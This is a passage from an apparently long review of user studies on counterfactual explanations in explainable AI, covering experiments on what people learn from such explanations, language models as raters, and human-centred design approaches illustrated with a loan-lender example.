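The 80.2 per cent figure is stronger evidence because it is based on 615 choices and on weights estimated in an earlier session. But the researchers recruited a narrow sample, through student mailing lists at one American university, personal contacts and social media. The loans were imaginary, the applications had only five features, and nobody had to carry out a plan. A lender would also have to ask each applicant to make many comparisons to learn her weights. Her limits are easier to obtain because she can state them when she asks for advice.

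### How people edit a misread image

People can also make counterfactuals themselves. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on handwritten digits and selected 50 images that it had misclassified. They told 42 computer science students how the images had been mislabelled (a 5 as a 3, for example) and asked them to edit the images to help the program label them correctly. They told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a smaller pilot, five people edited 30 misclassified doodles of things such as helicopters and pizzas.

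The researchers ran four methods on the same images and compared the results with the average human edit of each image. For the digits, people made larger changes than three of the methods, including Wachter and colleagues' nearest-counterfactual search. The fourth, REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's codes, made changes about as large as people's or larger. Telling the students to change as little as possible made their edits smaller, but still larger than the machine-made ones. Averaging the drawings can't have caused this, because the average of several edits is never larger than the typical edit.

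People's versions were also more typical of the correct class. For the digits, the network's average confidence was 0.94 on people's versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 on those from the four methods. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on it, while the methods changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. When it misclassified an unfinished pizza as a mushroom, people added the missing parts.

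Delaney and colleagues take this as evidence that people look for meaningful changes and aim for a good example of the correct class. The task may also explain the large edits. The students could not see the network's decision boundary, so even someone trying to make the smallest sufficient change had to guess, and it was safer to overshoot. A search program, by contrast, can test thousands of images against the network. The students also knew the right answer and had to help the program reach it, which is closer to repairing a drawing than to explaining why the network classified the image as a 3.

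The findings are still useful for deciding what to show a layperson, who will probably find rotor blades easier to understand than a few grey pixels.

### Language models as raters

Surveys are slow and expensive, and the 30 scenarios took each participant 42 minutes on average. Domnich and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could predict the ratings. They averaged people's answers for each scenario and scale, sorted the 240 averages into low, medium and high, and used the models to predict the category of each. Without training on the ratings, GPT-4 was correct in up to 63 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. After training on four-fifths of the ratings, two Llama models reached 85 per cent.

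In that test, the models had already seen other ratings of the same scenarios. When the researchers held back six entire scenarios, the best model's accuracy was 81 per cent, and it never confused low with high. The table shows its accuracy on those six scenarios, averaged over four runs.

| Scale | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 50% | 88% |
| Understandability | 92% | 100% |
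| Fairness | 67% | 100% |
| Consistency | 83% | 88% |
| Complexity | 42% | 83% |
| Completeness | 33% | 75% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% |

The perfect result for understandability means little, because the researchers had written every scenario clearly and none averaged below 3.9 out of 6. The model was good at predicting people's satisfaction, but it did worst on feasibility and trust, the two qualities that best predicted that satisfaction. Each figure is based on only six scenarios, so one difficult scenario could change it by 17 percentage points.

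Much stronger language models have appeared since and would probably do better, but an average rating would still not describe any particular person. In the later analysis of the same survey, people with medical or machine-learning backgrounds showed different rating patterns from the rest. When Domnich and colleagues trained the model separately on four individuals' answers, it matched three of them about 90 per cent of the time and the fourth only 66 per cent of the time.

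In her doctoral thesis, *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, Domnich (2025) presents these language-model raters as a consistent way to evaluate explanations on a large scale. They could be useful for discarding obviously poor methods before a survey, but training a method to score well with them would be riskier. Domnich and colleagues warn that developers might then produce explanations that the language model rates highly but that are no more useful to people, and they recommend using the raters alongside human judgements.

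## What people learn from counterfactual explanations

Someone can find an explanation clear and satisfying without learning anything from it. Ratings like those that Liedeker and colleagues collected record what people think of an explanation, so researchers have to set people a task to find out what they know or do after reading it.

### Four kinds of test

In one kind of test, people predict the model's next decision. For example, a volunteer sees several loan applicants, with the lender's decision on each and an explanation of it. She then sees a new applicant with an income of 36 and savings of 6 and predicts the model's decision. The lender requires savings plus half of income to reach 25, and this applicant has 24, so the right answer is a refusal. A control group sees the same applicants and decisions without explanations, because people can learn a lot from the decisions alone.

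Other experiments measure how well people do the task the model is meant to help with, such as judging who will repay a loan. If the model's answer stays on the screen, a good score may only mean that people copied it. Their scores after the help ends are better evidence of learning.

Reliance is the extent to which people follow the model. Ideally, they follow it only when it is right. Suppose it is right in eight cases out of ten. Someone who always follows it scores 80 per cent, and so does someone who overrules both errors but also two correct answers. To tell these two people apart, researchers need to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

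Many experiments also ask people how satisfied they are, how much they trust the model, or how well they think they understand it. Their answers may have little to do with how well they perform. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) cites a study by van der Waa and colleagues that found no correlation between how understandable people thought a system was and any objective measure of their performance. People who can predict a model's output also don't necessarily rely on it sensibly. Participants in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could easily predict the output of a clear model with few features, but this did not help them notice when it was wrong.

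A 2021 survey of 100 methods for generating counterfactuals found that the developers of 25 had tested theirs on users, typically against no explanation at all, and that only 7 had compared one method with another. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 per cent as the share with any user evaluation, but that is the share whose developers compared methods. Much of the evidence on what people learn therefore comes from experiments on counterfactual explanations in general, often with examples the researchers wrote by hand.

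### Counterfactual and causal explanations

A causal explanation cites the facts behind a decision, as in "the bank refused you because your income was low". It is the natural alternative to a counterfactual explanation, and Ruth Byrne and her colleagues have compared the two in several experiments.

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Byrne tested 127 people with a simulated app that predicted whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. Participants saw counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or plain descriptions, then predicted the app's decisions in new cases. Both kinds of explanation led to more accurate predictions than the descriptions. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy at most slightly more than causal ones, but participants found them more satisfying and trustworthy.

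The lender's rule helps to explain why the difference in accuracy was so small. If an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 is refused, the causal explanation might be that their income was too low, and the counterfactual explanation that an income of 40 would have been enough. People can tell from the counterfactual that an applicant with an income of 42 and the same savings would be accepted, but not whether one with an income of 30 and savings of 11 would be, because it gives no information about how much savings count. The counterfactual group would have little advantage on a test made up mostly of cases where only savings differ. Both groups had also seen the same decisions and could work out part of the rule from them.

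Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations about categorical features, such as whether the driver had a full or empty stomach, more readily than explanations about continuous ones, such as body weight. A single counterfactual covers both values of a two-valued feature, but for a continuous feature it gives only one value that would change one person's result, and that value depends on the person's other features. Methods that measure sparsity by counting changed features treat both kinds alike, although continuous features may be much harder to learn from.

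Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments with 731 people in all, on a familiar subject (the alcohol limit) and an unfamiliar one (chemical safety). When participants had to predict the system's decisions, they rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted no better with them. When they had to make the decisions themselves, counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did.

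Familiarity with the subject helped only when the system's decisions were right. Participants then judged alcohol cases more accurately than chemical cases and found the explanations for them more helpful. When the decisions were wrong, participants were less accurate about alcohol than about chemicals and found the alcohol explanations less helpful. This makes sense for the prediction task, because someone who knows how drinking affects people will expect a sensible answer and fail to predict the system's odd one, while someone who knows nothing about the chemicals has no such expectation. This is a problem for using explanations to expose faulty models, because the people who check a model usually know its subject.

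Other groups have reported similarly mixed results. In an experiment by van der Waa, described by Kuhl and colleagues, people used a hypothetical decision aid for diabetes patients. Counterfactual explanations helped them identify the features behind the system's advice better than examples or no explanation did. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, people did equally well at prediction and diagnosis whether they were given counterfactual explanations, statements about what would happen if they made a change, or simple descriptions. They also rated all three as about equally helpful. Lim and colleagues found that people told how a system's output could have been different learned something about its rules, but only those told why it had acted as it did performed consistently better.

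### Feeding aliens

Prior knowledge complicates all these comparisons, since people come to an experiment on drinking or loans with opinions about the subject. Kuhl and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a subject. In the Alien Zoo, an online game, the player looks after a group of aliens and chooses which plants to feed them. A model predicts how well each diet works, and the group grows or shrinks accordingly. Some players are regularly told which choice of plants would have produced a better result. The others see only how their aliens are doing and have to work out the diet from that.

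Players who received counterfactual explanations did better at the game than players without them and gave higher usability ratings. Their better performance is stronger evidence of learning than a correct answer to a single question, because players have to apply what they learned in round after round. But the game suits counterfactual explanations unusually well, because each one names a better diet that the player can try in the next round. A refused loan applicant cannot test changes so quickly or so often.

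In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), Kuhl and colleagues used the same game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. Some players received the nearest counterfactual and others a plausible one, which the program had kept close to typical data. The players who received the nearest counterfactuals learned more, although the two groups reported similar experiences. Many of the methods that keep counterfactuals plausible are based on the assumption that people find plausible ones more useful. Players of this game did not know what a typical alien diet was, so plausibility could not help them, and the smaller change made it easier to see which plant mattered. The result may not apply to loans, where a borrower would immediately recognise an absurd counterfactual.

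The other study, *For Better or Worse* (2023), compared alternatives with better and worse outcomes. An example of a worse alternative would be telling the lender's applicant that she would have been further from approval if she had saved less. The 161 players received better alternatives, worse ones, a mixture, or no explanation. Those given better alternatives performed best and could say more about how the system worked than those given worse ones. A mixture was more useful than worse alternatives alone or no explanation. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that explanations work best when they match the goal of the task, which here was to make the group grow. Someone who wants to keep an approval, such as a borrower whose loan is due for renewal, might benefit more from hearing what would lose it, though the game did not test this.

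### Ranges instead of single values

An interval explanation gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. The lender could tell the applicant that she would have been approved with an income between 30 and 34 and savings between 10 and 13. Every combination in those ranges has to lead to approval, and here it does, since even the lowest values score 15 + 10 = 25. She might learn more about the model from the ranges than from a single point, and they leave her some room for error when she follows the advice.

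Röber and colleagues tested this on 236 people recruited online. A model estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Each participant received no explanation, a feature attribution, a single counterfactual or an interval explanation. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would have lowered the model's estimate by €50,000, and each interval covered a tenth of the feature's range. The researchers also varied whether participants saw text, a table or a picture, so that no type of explanation benefited from a better layout.

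In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the model's estimate with the explanation and guessed the true price. Compared with the control group's errors, the interval group's were smaller by about 0.16 of a standard deviation, the single-counterfactual group's by 0.12 and the feature-attribution group's by 0.10, on a scale the researchers had adjusted for skew. Only the interval group's reduction was statistically significant. The p-value for single counterfactuals was 0.079, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the explanations had no effect, which is above the usual limit of 5 per cent.

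The experiment by Röber and colleagues supports the claim that people with interval explanations guessed prices slightly better than people with none. It does not support their statement that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types, because none of the differences between the three types was significant. An effect of 0.16 just inside the significance limit is nearly the same as an effect of 0.12 just outside it.

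Even that may not reflect understanding, because participants could see the model's estimate and would have guessed better by staying closer to it, as long as it was reasonably accurate. Another 20 rounds tested understanding more directly by hiding the estimate and asking participants to predict it. No group predicted it significantly better than another.

In the last 30 rounds, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own, and choosing accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a gift card. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group, but only when participants could see all the house's features. When three of the ten features were hidden, every group chose the model most of the time and the difference disappeared. Choosing the model was usually sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. However,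 the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether interval explanations help people reject bad estimates or make them more willing to accept any estimate.

### Answering the choice a person was about to make

Someone choosing between options with a model's help may need a contrastive explanation that compares the model's suggestion with the option they had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on whether people learn from that comparison.

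The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. Most people would suggest resistance training, but the right answer is pilates. To explain this, the program needs to know what the participant is likely to choose, and it uses a second model trained on the choices of earlier participants. For each aspect c of the task, such as flexibility, it then calculates

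Δ_c = w_c · [g_c(x, A) − g_c(x, B)]

where x is Natalie, A is the suggested exercise and B is the one people usually choose. The function g_c measures how well an exercise suits her in that aspect, and w_c is the weight of that aspect, which the researchers estimated from an expert's choices. Where Δ_c is positive, the suggestion is better, and where it is negative, the usual choice is better. A language model turns the differences into text. Natalie's explanation concedes that resistance training may build more muscle and adds that pilates does more for flexibility.

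Participants first chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people with one of the treatments below, and then for another five without help. The researchers analysed results from 628 participants. The figures from the last stage measure learning, adjusted for how well each participant did at the start.

| Treatment | Correct during the treatment | Correct afterwards, without help |
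|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 31% | 32% |
| Suggestion with the reasons for it | 58% | 39% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the participant's own earlier choice | 57% | 43% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the usual choice | 56% | 47% |

Contrasting the suggestion with the usual choice led to more learning than giving reasons for the suggestion alone. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.35:

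d = (M₁ − M₂)/s

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups and s is the standard deviation of individual scores. At 0.35, a random member of the first group would beat a random member of the second about 60 per cent of the time. In absolute terms, the gain was eight percentage points on a test of five questions, or less than half a question. Compared with no suggestion at all, d was 0.65.

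The evidence that predicting people's choices improved learning is weaker. People learned only slightly more when the alternative was their predicted choice than when it was a random exercise (d = 0.26), and the difference was not quite significant. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise often met some of the person's needs, which made it a reasonable alternative. In medicine, a random treatment would usually be absurd, so predicting the doctor's first thought well might matter more.

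None of the explanations stopped participants from relying too much on the simulated AI. It was right in 10 of the 14 cases. When it was wrong, participants with its help chose correctly 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for participants working alone on the same cases. Under every treatment, participants with the AI's help followed the wrong suggestion in more than half of these cases. The contrast was unlikely to help here, because the program compared its wrong suggestion with an even worse exercise. Showing a better alternative in such cases would be a fairer test, but the program would have to detect that its suggestion was wrong.

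Participants could not tell how much they had learned, as the correlation between learning and how competent they felt was 0.01. Those who had to choose before seeing the suggestion felt less competent, less free in their decisions and less connected to the AI than those who immediately saw the contrast with the usual choice. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have dropped the version that made people choose first, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

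### What people say they prefer

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six kinds of explanation in written scenarios about matters such as loans, medical diagnoses and self-driving cars. One kind listed all the causes of a decision. Three were contrastive and compared the person with an altered version of herself, with her own past, or with someone who got the other result. The other two pointed to similar people with the same result. Ratings varied with the scenario, the person and the mental effort involved, and the contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand, despite the psychological case for them.

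Participants may have rated the contrastive explanations lower because they wanted more detail, not because they disliked contrasts. All three were short and mentioned only a few causes, whereas the complete explanation mentioned every cause. Ahn and colleagues measured only opinions, so a less popular explanation could still have taught people more.

The kind of explanation people prefer also depends on the situation. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) tested explanations for smart homes, where fixed rules control devices. If a lamp comes on unexpectedly, a causal explanation identifies the rule that switched it on, and a counterfactual explanation describes what would have kept it off. The 17 participants preferred causal explanations when they had little time, because the wording was simpler, but preferred counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix the problem.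 With so few participants, this is mainly a plausible hypothesis for larger studies to test.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patients' stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning than the physicians did. This fits their different needs, since a patient may want to know what she could change, while a physician needs the mechanism to check whether the diagnosis makes sense. Domnich and colleagues mention earlier work in which doctors preferred the least sparse explanations, those with the most causes.

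### Why liking and learning come apart

People can judge immediately whether an explanation is clear, specific and relevant to their problem, but less easily whether it would help them predict the next decision, because that depends on cases they have not yet seen. "With an income of £45,000 you would have been offered the loan" is clear, specific and relevant, so it can satisfy an applicant completely while giving her only one point on the decision boundary. In Upadhyay and colleagues' internship experiment, most participants likewise preferred the counterfactual, although it often led them to slower plans.

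In a study by Wang and Yin, described by Domnich and colleagues, counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions of a model's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident. One possible reason is that people who learn more about a model also discover more cases they are unsure about. Another is that counterfactual questions take more effort, which people may not enjoy even if they learn from it. In an experiment by Lage and colleagues, cited by Kuhl and colleagues, people took longer to answer counterfactual questions than other questions. In Buçinca and colleagues' data, learning had a slight negative correlation with enjoyment (−0.09), which is too weak to prove much but gives no reason to measure people's enjoyment instead of testing what they learned.

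Trust is an especially poor substitute. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how connected they felt to the AI, including how much they trusted it. Participants with higher scores tended to give more correct answers (a correlation of 0.26) but also to follow more wrong suggestions (0.22). Both would happen if people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its suggestions. Leaving information out of an explanation can also increase trust. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people trusted a model more when its explanations avoided sensitive features such as race and gender. A counterfactual explanation that happens to leave race unchanged could have the same effect.

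### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the conflict comes from what researchers count as understanding. Kuhl and colleagues cite van der Waa's diabetes experiment as a success for counterfactual explanations, because people became better at naming the features behind the advice. Röber and colleagues list it among the experiments that failed to confirm an improvement in objective understanding. An explanation can teach people that a system considers blood sugar without teaching them what it will recommend at a given level.

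The comparison group matters just as much. Röber and colleagues cite Warren's study on both sides of the debate. Participants in the study predicted better with counterfactual explanations than with plain descriptions, which supports the view that counterfactual explanations help. But they predicted hardly any better than with causal explanations, which suggests that the counterfactual form adds little. Both conclusions can be true, since almost any relevant information about a decision is likely to be more useful than none.

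A counterfactual explanation describes a specific change that would alter a model's decision. It should therefore help most when people can make that change and see what happens, as in the Alien Zoo, and least when they have to predict decisions about unrelated cases. Most of the experiments fit this pattern. In Celar and Byrne's, for example, counterfactual explanations improved people's own decisions but not their predictions. Dai and colleagues' results fit less well, because the explanations didn't help participants on either of two tasks.

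The explanations also vary in ways unrelated to their logical form. The early experiments that found a benefit used counterfactuals that changed a single feature. When a group at the University of Ulm varied the number of changed features, people preferred two or three changes to one, so experiments with one-feature explanations may underrate counterfactuals. Format can matter more than content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), a healthcare study, compared different explanations and found that an apparent preference for one type was largely a preference for text. An experiment that compares a counterfactual sentence with a bar chart of feature weights may therefore measure how well people read charts.

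People bring different knowledge and habits to the task. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants more willing to consider opposing views scored 52 per cent after seeing the suggestion contrasted with the usual choice, while the others scored 42 per cent. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The tendency to believe a wrong diagnosis fell sharply with clinical training, though not to zero. Most experiments on counterfactual explanations recruit laypeople online, so their results may overstate how easily specialists would be misled and understate how much detail they would want.

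Many of the experiments are also too small to settle the question. With 60 people in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Röber and colleagues had about that many people per group, and Warren and colleagues had fewer. Buçinca and colleagues had about 125, enough to detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, the size of the effect they found between two kinds of explanation. If differences of that size are typical, most of the smaller studies would find no significant difference between counterfactual and causal explanations even if one worked better. A study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

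## Designing explanations from the needs of those who receive them

Most of the experiments on what people learn from explanations tested ones that researchers had already designed. Human-centred explainable AI starts with the people who will receive an explanation, before anyone designs it. Ehsan, Wintersberger, Liao and colleagues (2021) argued for this approach in *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, a proposal for a workshop at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference. Sandra Wachter, one of the proposal's eight authors, had defined counterfactual explanations in a 2017 paper with Mittelstadt and Russell.

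### Who, why and where

Ehsan and colleagues begin with Miller's complaint that researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation rather than on what the intended audience needs. The weak correlations between automated measures and people's ratings suggest that those intuitions are unreliable.

Another premise of this approach is that different groups understand the word "explainable" differently, which sociologists of technology call interpretive flexibility. Some researchers use explainability, interpretability and transparency as synonyms. Others call a system explainable if people can easily understand its decisions, even when the explanation does not describe how the model works. A counterfactual explanation meets the second standard but does not make the model transparent. A lender could therefore call its system explainable and a critic could disagree, and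 each could be right by their own definition.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that designers first have to settle who wants the explanation, why, and where they will use it. "Who" covers groups such as developers, people who make decisions with a model's help, people affected by those decisions, and regulators. "Why" covers purposes such as checking fairness, learning about causes or protecting privacy. "Where" covers the field of application and its circumstances. For example, an engineer and a passenger need different explanations of an automated car's decisions. Scepticism may also be more useful than trust in settings where mistakes are dangerous.

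The premises do not quite establish that these questions must come first. Wachter and colleagues' search can be run without information about who will read the result, and the same program can serve an applicant or a developer. The recipient matters when deciding how to set up the search and use its results, including which features may change, how to measure distance, how many alternatives to show, and what counts as success. The argument is therefore stronger as a rule for choosing and judging explanations than for inventing methods.

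### Making the principle concrete

Ehsan and colleagues want to operationalise these ideas at the conceptual, methodological and technical levels. They hope for frameworks, evaluation methods that transfer between contexts, and design guidelines, but they don't say exactly what belongs at each level.

A lender could design an explanation for the refused applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 at three levels. At the conceptual level, it decides what "explainable" means for her, perhaps that she can find a way to qualify within a year. At the methodological level, it chooses how to measure this, such as by the share of refused applicants who pick a workable plan after reading the explanation. At the technical level, it builds a search that considers only changes she says she can make.

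Ehsan and colleagues add that people can operationalise an idea without all using the same definition. An auditor could define an explainable system as one whose biases she can detect, while the lender keeps its own definition for applicants. Each definition would still be precise enough to test an explanation against. If only two in ten applicants picked a workable plan, the explanation would fall short of the lender's definition.

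The drawback is that nobody can rank the two systems on one scale. Ehsan and colleagues leave this problem open. Their workshop questions include how to develop evaluation methods that transfer between contexts, and what could go wrong if everyone adopted standard measures.

### A bank of questions

Designers can find out what people need by collecting their questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, began with the explanations that existing methods could produce and worked out which questions each could answer. They added questions about a model's data, output and performance, making nine types of question in all. The table applies these types to the lender that requires savings plus half of income to reach 25.

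| Type of question | Example from the refused applicant | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the lender decide? | Savings plus half of income must reach 25 |
| Why | Why did the lender refuse me? | Income gave you 15 points and savings 5 |
| Why not | Why did I not get an offer? | You were 5 points short of people who did |
| How to be that | What would get me an offer? | 10 more in income or 5 more in savings |
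| How to still be this | What could change without getting me an offer? | Any rise in savings of less than 5 |
| What if | What if I saved 3 more? | You would score 23 and still be refused |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Its error rates for similar applicants |
| Data | Whose loans did it learn from? | The source, age and gaps of the records |
| Output | What does the refusal cover? | This loan only, or other products too |

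Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about the questions that users of their products asked. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Another 22 were too specific to one product, and the remaining 24 led to new entries, such as how the system would change over time and what other people's experience with it had been.

The designers also sorted the question cards by priority. "Why" and "why not" shared a card that often ranked at the top, and users of every product had asked such questions. "What if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" shared a card that did not rank high, and the designers mentioned only three such questions from users.

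Counterfactual explanations can still answer questions on both cards. In the table, the answers to "why not" and "how to be that" both depend on the missing 5 points. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, say that people ask "why not" when a result surprises them and "how to be that" when they want to change it, which calls for the smallest or most achievable change. One designer complained that LIME, the feature-attribution method, could show that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would do better.

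The low ranking is also weak evidence of what loan applicants need. Liao and colleagues interviewed designers at one company rather than users, and concentrated on products that support work such as analysis and decision-making. Few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. Some designers became interested once they saw the card. One thought supply-chain managers could use "what if" questions to compare the costs of different plans.

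In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later built a design process around the question bank. A design team collects users' questions, chooses techniques that can answer them, and evaluates the design against the same questions. The researchers demonstrated the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

### Showing what other users did

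Analysing a model cannot answer all of its users' questions. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Upol Ehsan describes a company whose AI tool helped security analysts manage a firewall. The tool was accurate and explained its recommendations, but analysts hardly used it. Ehsan's interviews and observations suggested that they thought it unfair that they would be blamed if the tool was wrong. They wanted to see how colleagues had handled similar recommendations. Ehsan reports that engagement "shot through the roof" after the company added this information, but gives no figures.

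*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) introduces social transparency, which means showing who did what with a system's recommendations, when, and why. The researchers developed the idea in workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, then interviewed 29 others who used or built AI systems. The interviewees imagined selling software to a client. After seeing a mock-up with a recommended price of $100 and the features behind it, they named a price and rated their confidence. They then saw what three colleagues had done with the tool's earlier recommendations, including a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

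After seeing this history, 26 of the 29 lowered their price. The average fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Participants said the history gave them facts missing from the model, such as the effects of the pandemic and what their employer would tolerate. They ranked what colleagues had done and why above who the colleagues were and when they had done it.

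The researchers did not design the study to measure these effects. It had no comparison group, and nobody could check whether $73.80 was a better price. The participants' prices also became much more alike, as they would if people were copying the examples. A different set of three invented colleagues might have pushed prices up and made people just as confident.

One participant also warned that employers who like to monitor their staff could misuse such records. In lending, the records could spread prejudice as well as experience, because an officer who sees that colleagues usually refuse people from one district may start to do the same.

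### One refusal, three recipients

At least three people need different things from an explanation of why the lender refused the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5.

The applicant wants to know whether the lender has her details right, what would get her an offer, and how long that would take. A counterfactual can help with all three, but one may not be enough. Suppose she has savings of 11, which would give her 26 points, but the lender has recorded 5 by mistake. The explanation "with an income of 40 instead of 30 you would have received an offer" includes her correct income but not her savings, so she has no reason to suspect an error. A second counterfactual, "with savings of 10 instead of 5", would let her see the mistake immediately.

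Researchers could test explanations for loan applicants by giving people a financial situation, a set of personal limits and a refusal letter, and planting an error in half of the lender's records. One group would read counterfactuals and another a list of the main reasons. The researchers would count how many people in each group found the error and how many chose a plan that worked within their limits. A more expensive test would follow real applicants until they applied again.

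A loan officer has to decide whether to accept the model's refusal or overrule it. Suppose the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. If the counterfactual shows that the new income would reverse the decision, the officer has reason to check the contract. But the counterfactual doesn't show how often the model is wrong about people like the applicant. Liao and Varshney report that, in several studies, showing the uncertainty of each prediction helped people judge when to rely on a model more than explaining the prediction did. The officer probably needs to see the model's uncertainty before the counterfactual.

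In a suitable test, loan officers would judge past applications with a counterfactual, an uncertainty estimate, both or neither. Researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes the officers corrected and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly changed. The applications would have to be ones that led to loans, perhaps from before the lender introduced the model, since nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

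An auditor wants to know whether the lender treats groups of people differently. Suppose again that the model secretly adds 2 points for men. If the auditor resubmits the application as a man's, the score rises to 22 but the lender still refuses the loan, so an auditor who sees only decisions learns nothing from this test. She would find the bias by testing an application with an income of 30 and savings of 8, which scores 23 and is refused if the applicant is a woman, but scores 25 and is approved if the applicant is a man.

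The auditor therefore needs many cases, preferably with their scores. She can still use a counterfactual search, but she should change only sex, which a search for advice must keep fixed, and count how many decisions switch. Liao and Varshney describe an experiment by Jonathan Dodge and colleagues in which contrastive explanations helped people notice that a model treated similar individuals from different groups differently. To test an auditing tool, researchers could prepare 20 models, plant a bias in ten, and count how many biased models the auditors found and how many fair ones they wrongly flagged.

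### How often researchers ask people

Explainable AI methods are rarely tested with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, excluded 16 that were off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had evaluated their method with people, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers identified.

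The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 per cent. However, they also cite a review by Meike Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users, almost thirty times their own figure. The 0.7 per cent is best read as a minimum, but even if the share were one in five, most methods would still be untested on people.

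Many of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others used students to stand in for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with ones that contained obvious errors.

Cost is one reason for the shortage. Designers told Liao and colleagues in interviews that product teams with a release date were reluctant to spend time and money on explanations. Testing in context adds to the problem, because a result from loan officers may not apply to doctors, and two teams that use different tasks cannot easily compare their results. A computed measure such as sparsity takes almost no time or money and scores every method on the same scale.

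Suh and colleagues reply that machine learning researchers already accept these difficulties in the standard data sets they use to measure accuracy. Those data sets also took a long time to collect, contain human biases, and may not match the intended use. The comparison is only partly convincing, because researchers can reuse a data set thousands of times with little effort, whereas each new explanation needs new participants.

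Tests that are easy to run can lead developers to choose the wrong explanation. Liao and Varshney describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues which found that how well people predict a model's output can be a poor guide to whether an explanation improves their decisions. Developers can still use computed measures to discard bad candidates, then test whether the few that remain improve people's decisions. Studies can also be compared when their tasks differ. If the teams working with loan officers and doctors both include a group without explanations and report results separately for the model's mistakes, readers can see whether an explanation helped in each setting and by how much.

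### When people like what misleads them

Starting from the recipient could also go wrong if designers simply give people what they like. Liao and Varshney review several studies that show this danger. In one, people trusted a nutrition recommender about as much when its explanations contained no useful information as when they were real. In another, data scientists who used popular explanation tools became too confident that their models were ready for use. People can also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them, and one study found novices more prone to this than experts.

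A need is different from a preference. Asking why someone needs an explanation identifies its purpose, and designers can then test whether the explanation achieves it. If a loan officer needs explanations to catch the model's mistakes, an explanation that she likes but that makes her miss more of them has failed. The distinction helps only if designers measure directly whether explanations achieve their purpose.

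Designing explanations from recipients' needs also leaves open whose purpose counts. A lender may want explanations that reduce complaints, while a refused applicant may want one that helps her make a justified complaint. The lender pays for the design and can describe its own aim as the applicant's need. Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2022) raised this problem in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the proposal for the second workshop, when they asked how to stop companies from using explanations as weapons, for example to create excessive trust, and how to prevent "ethics washing", in which a company talks about ethics without acting on it. Outsiders such as auditors could set the tests for explanations, but only if someone gives them access and authority.

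### More frameworks than tested designs?

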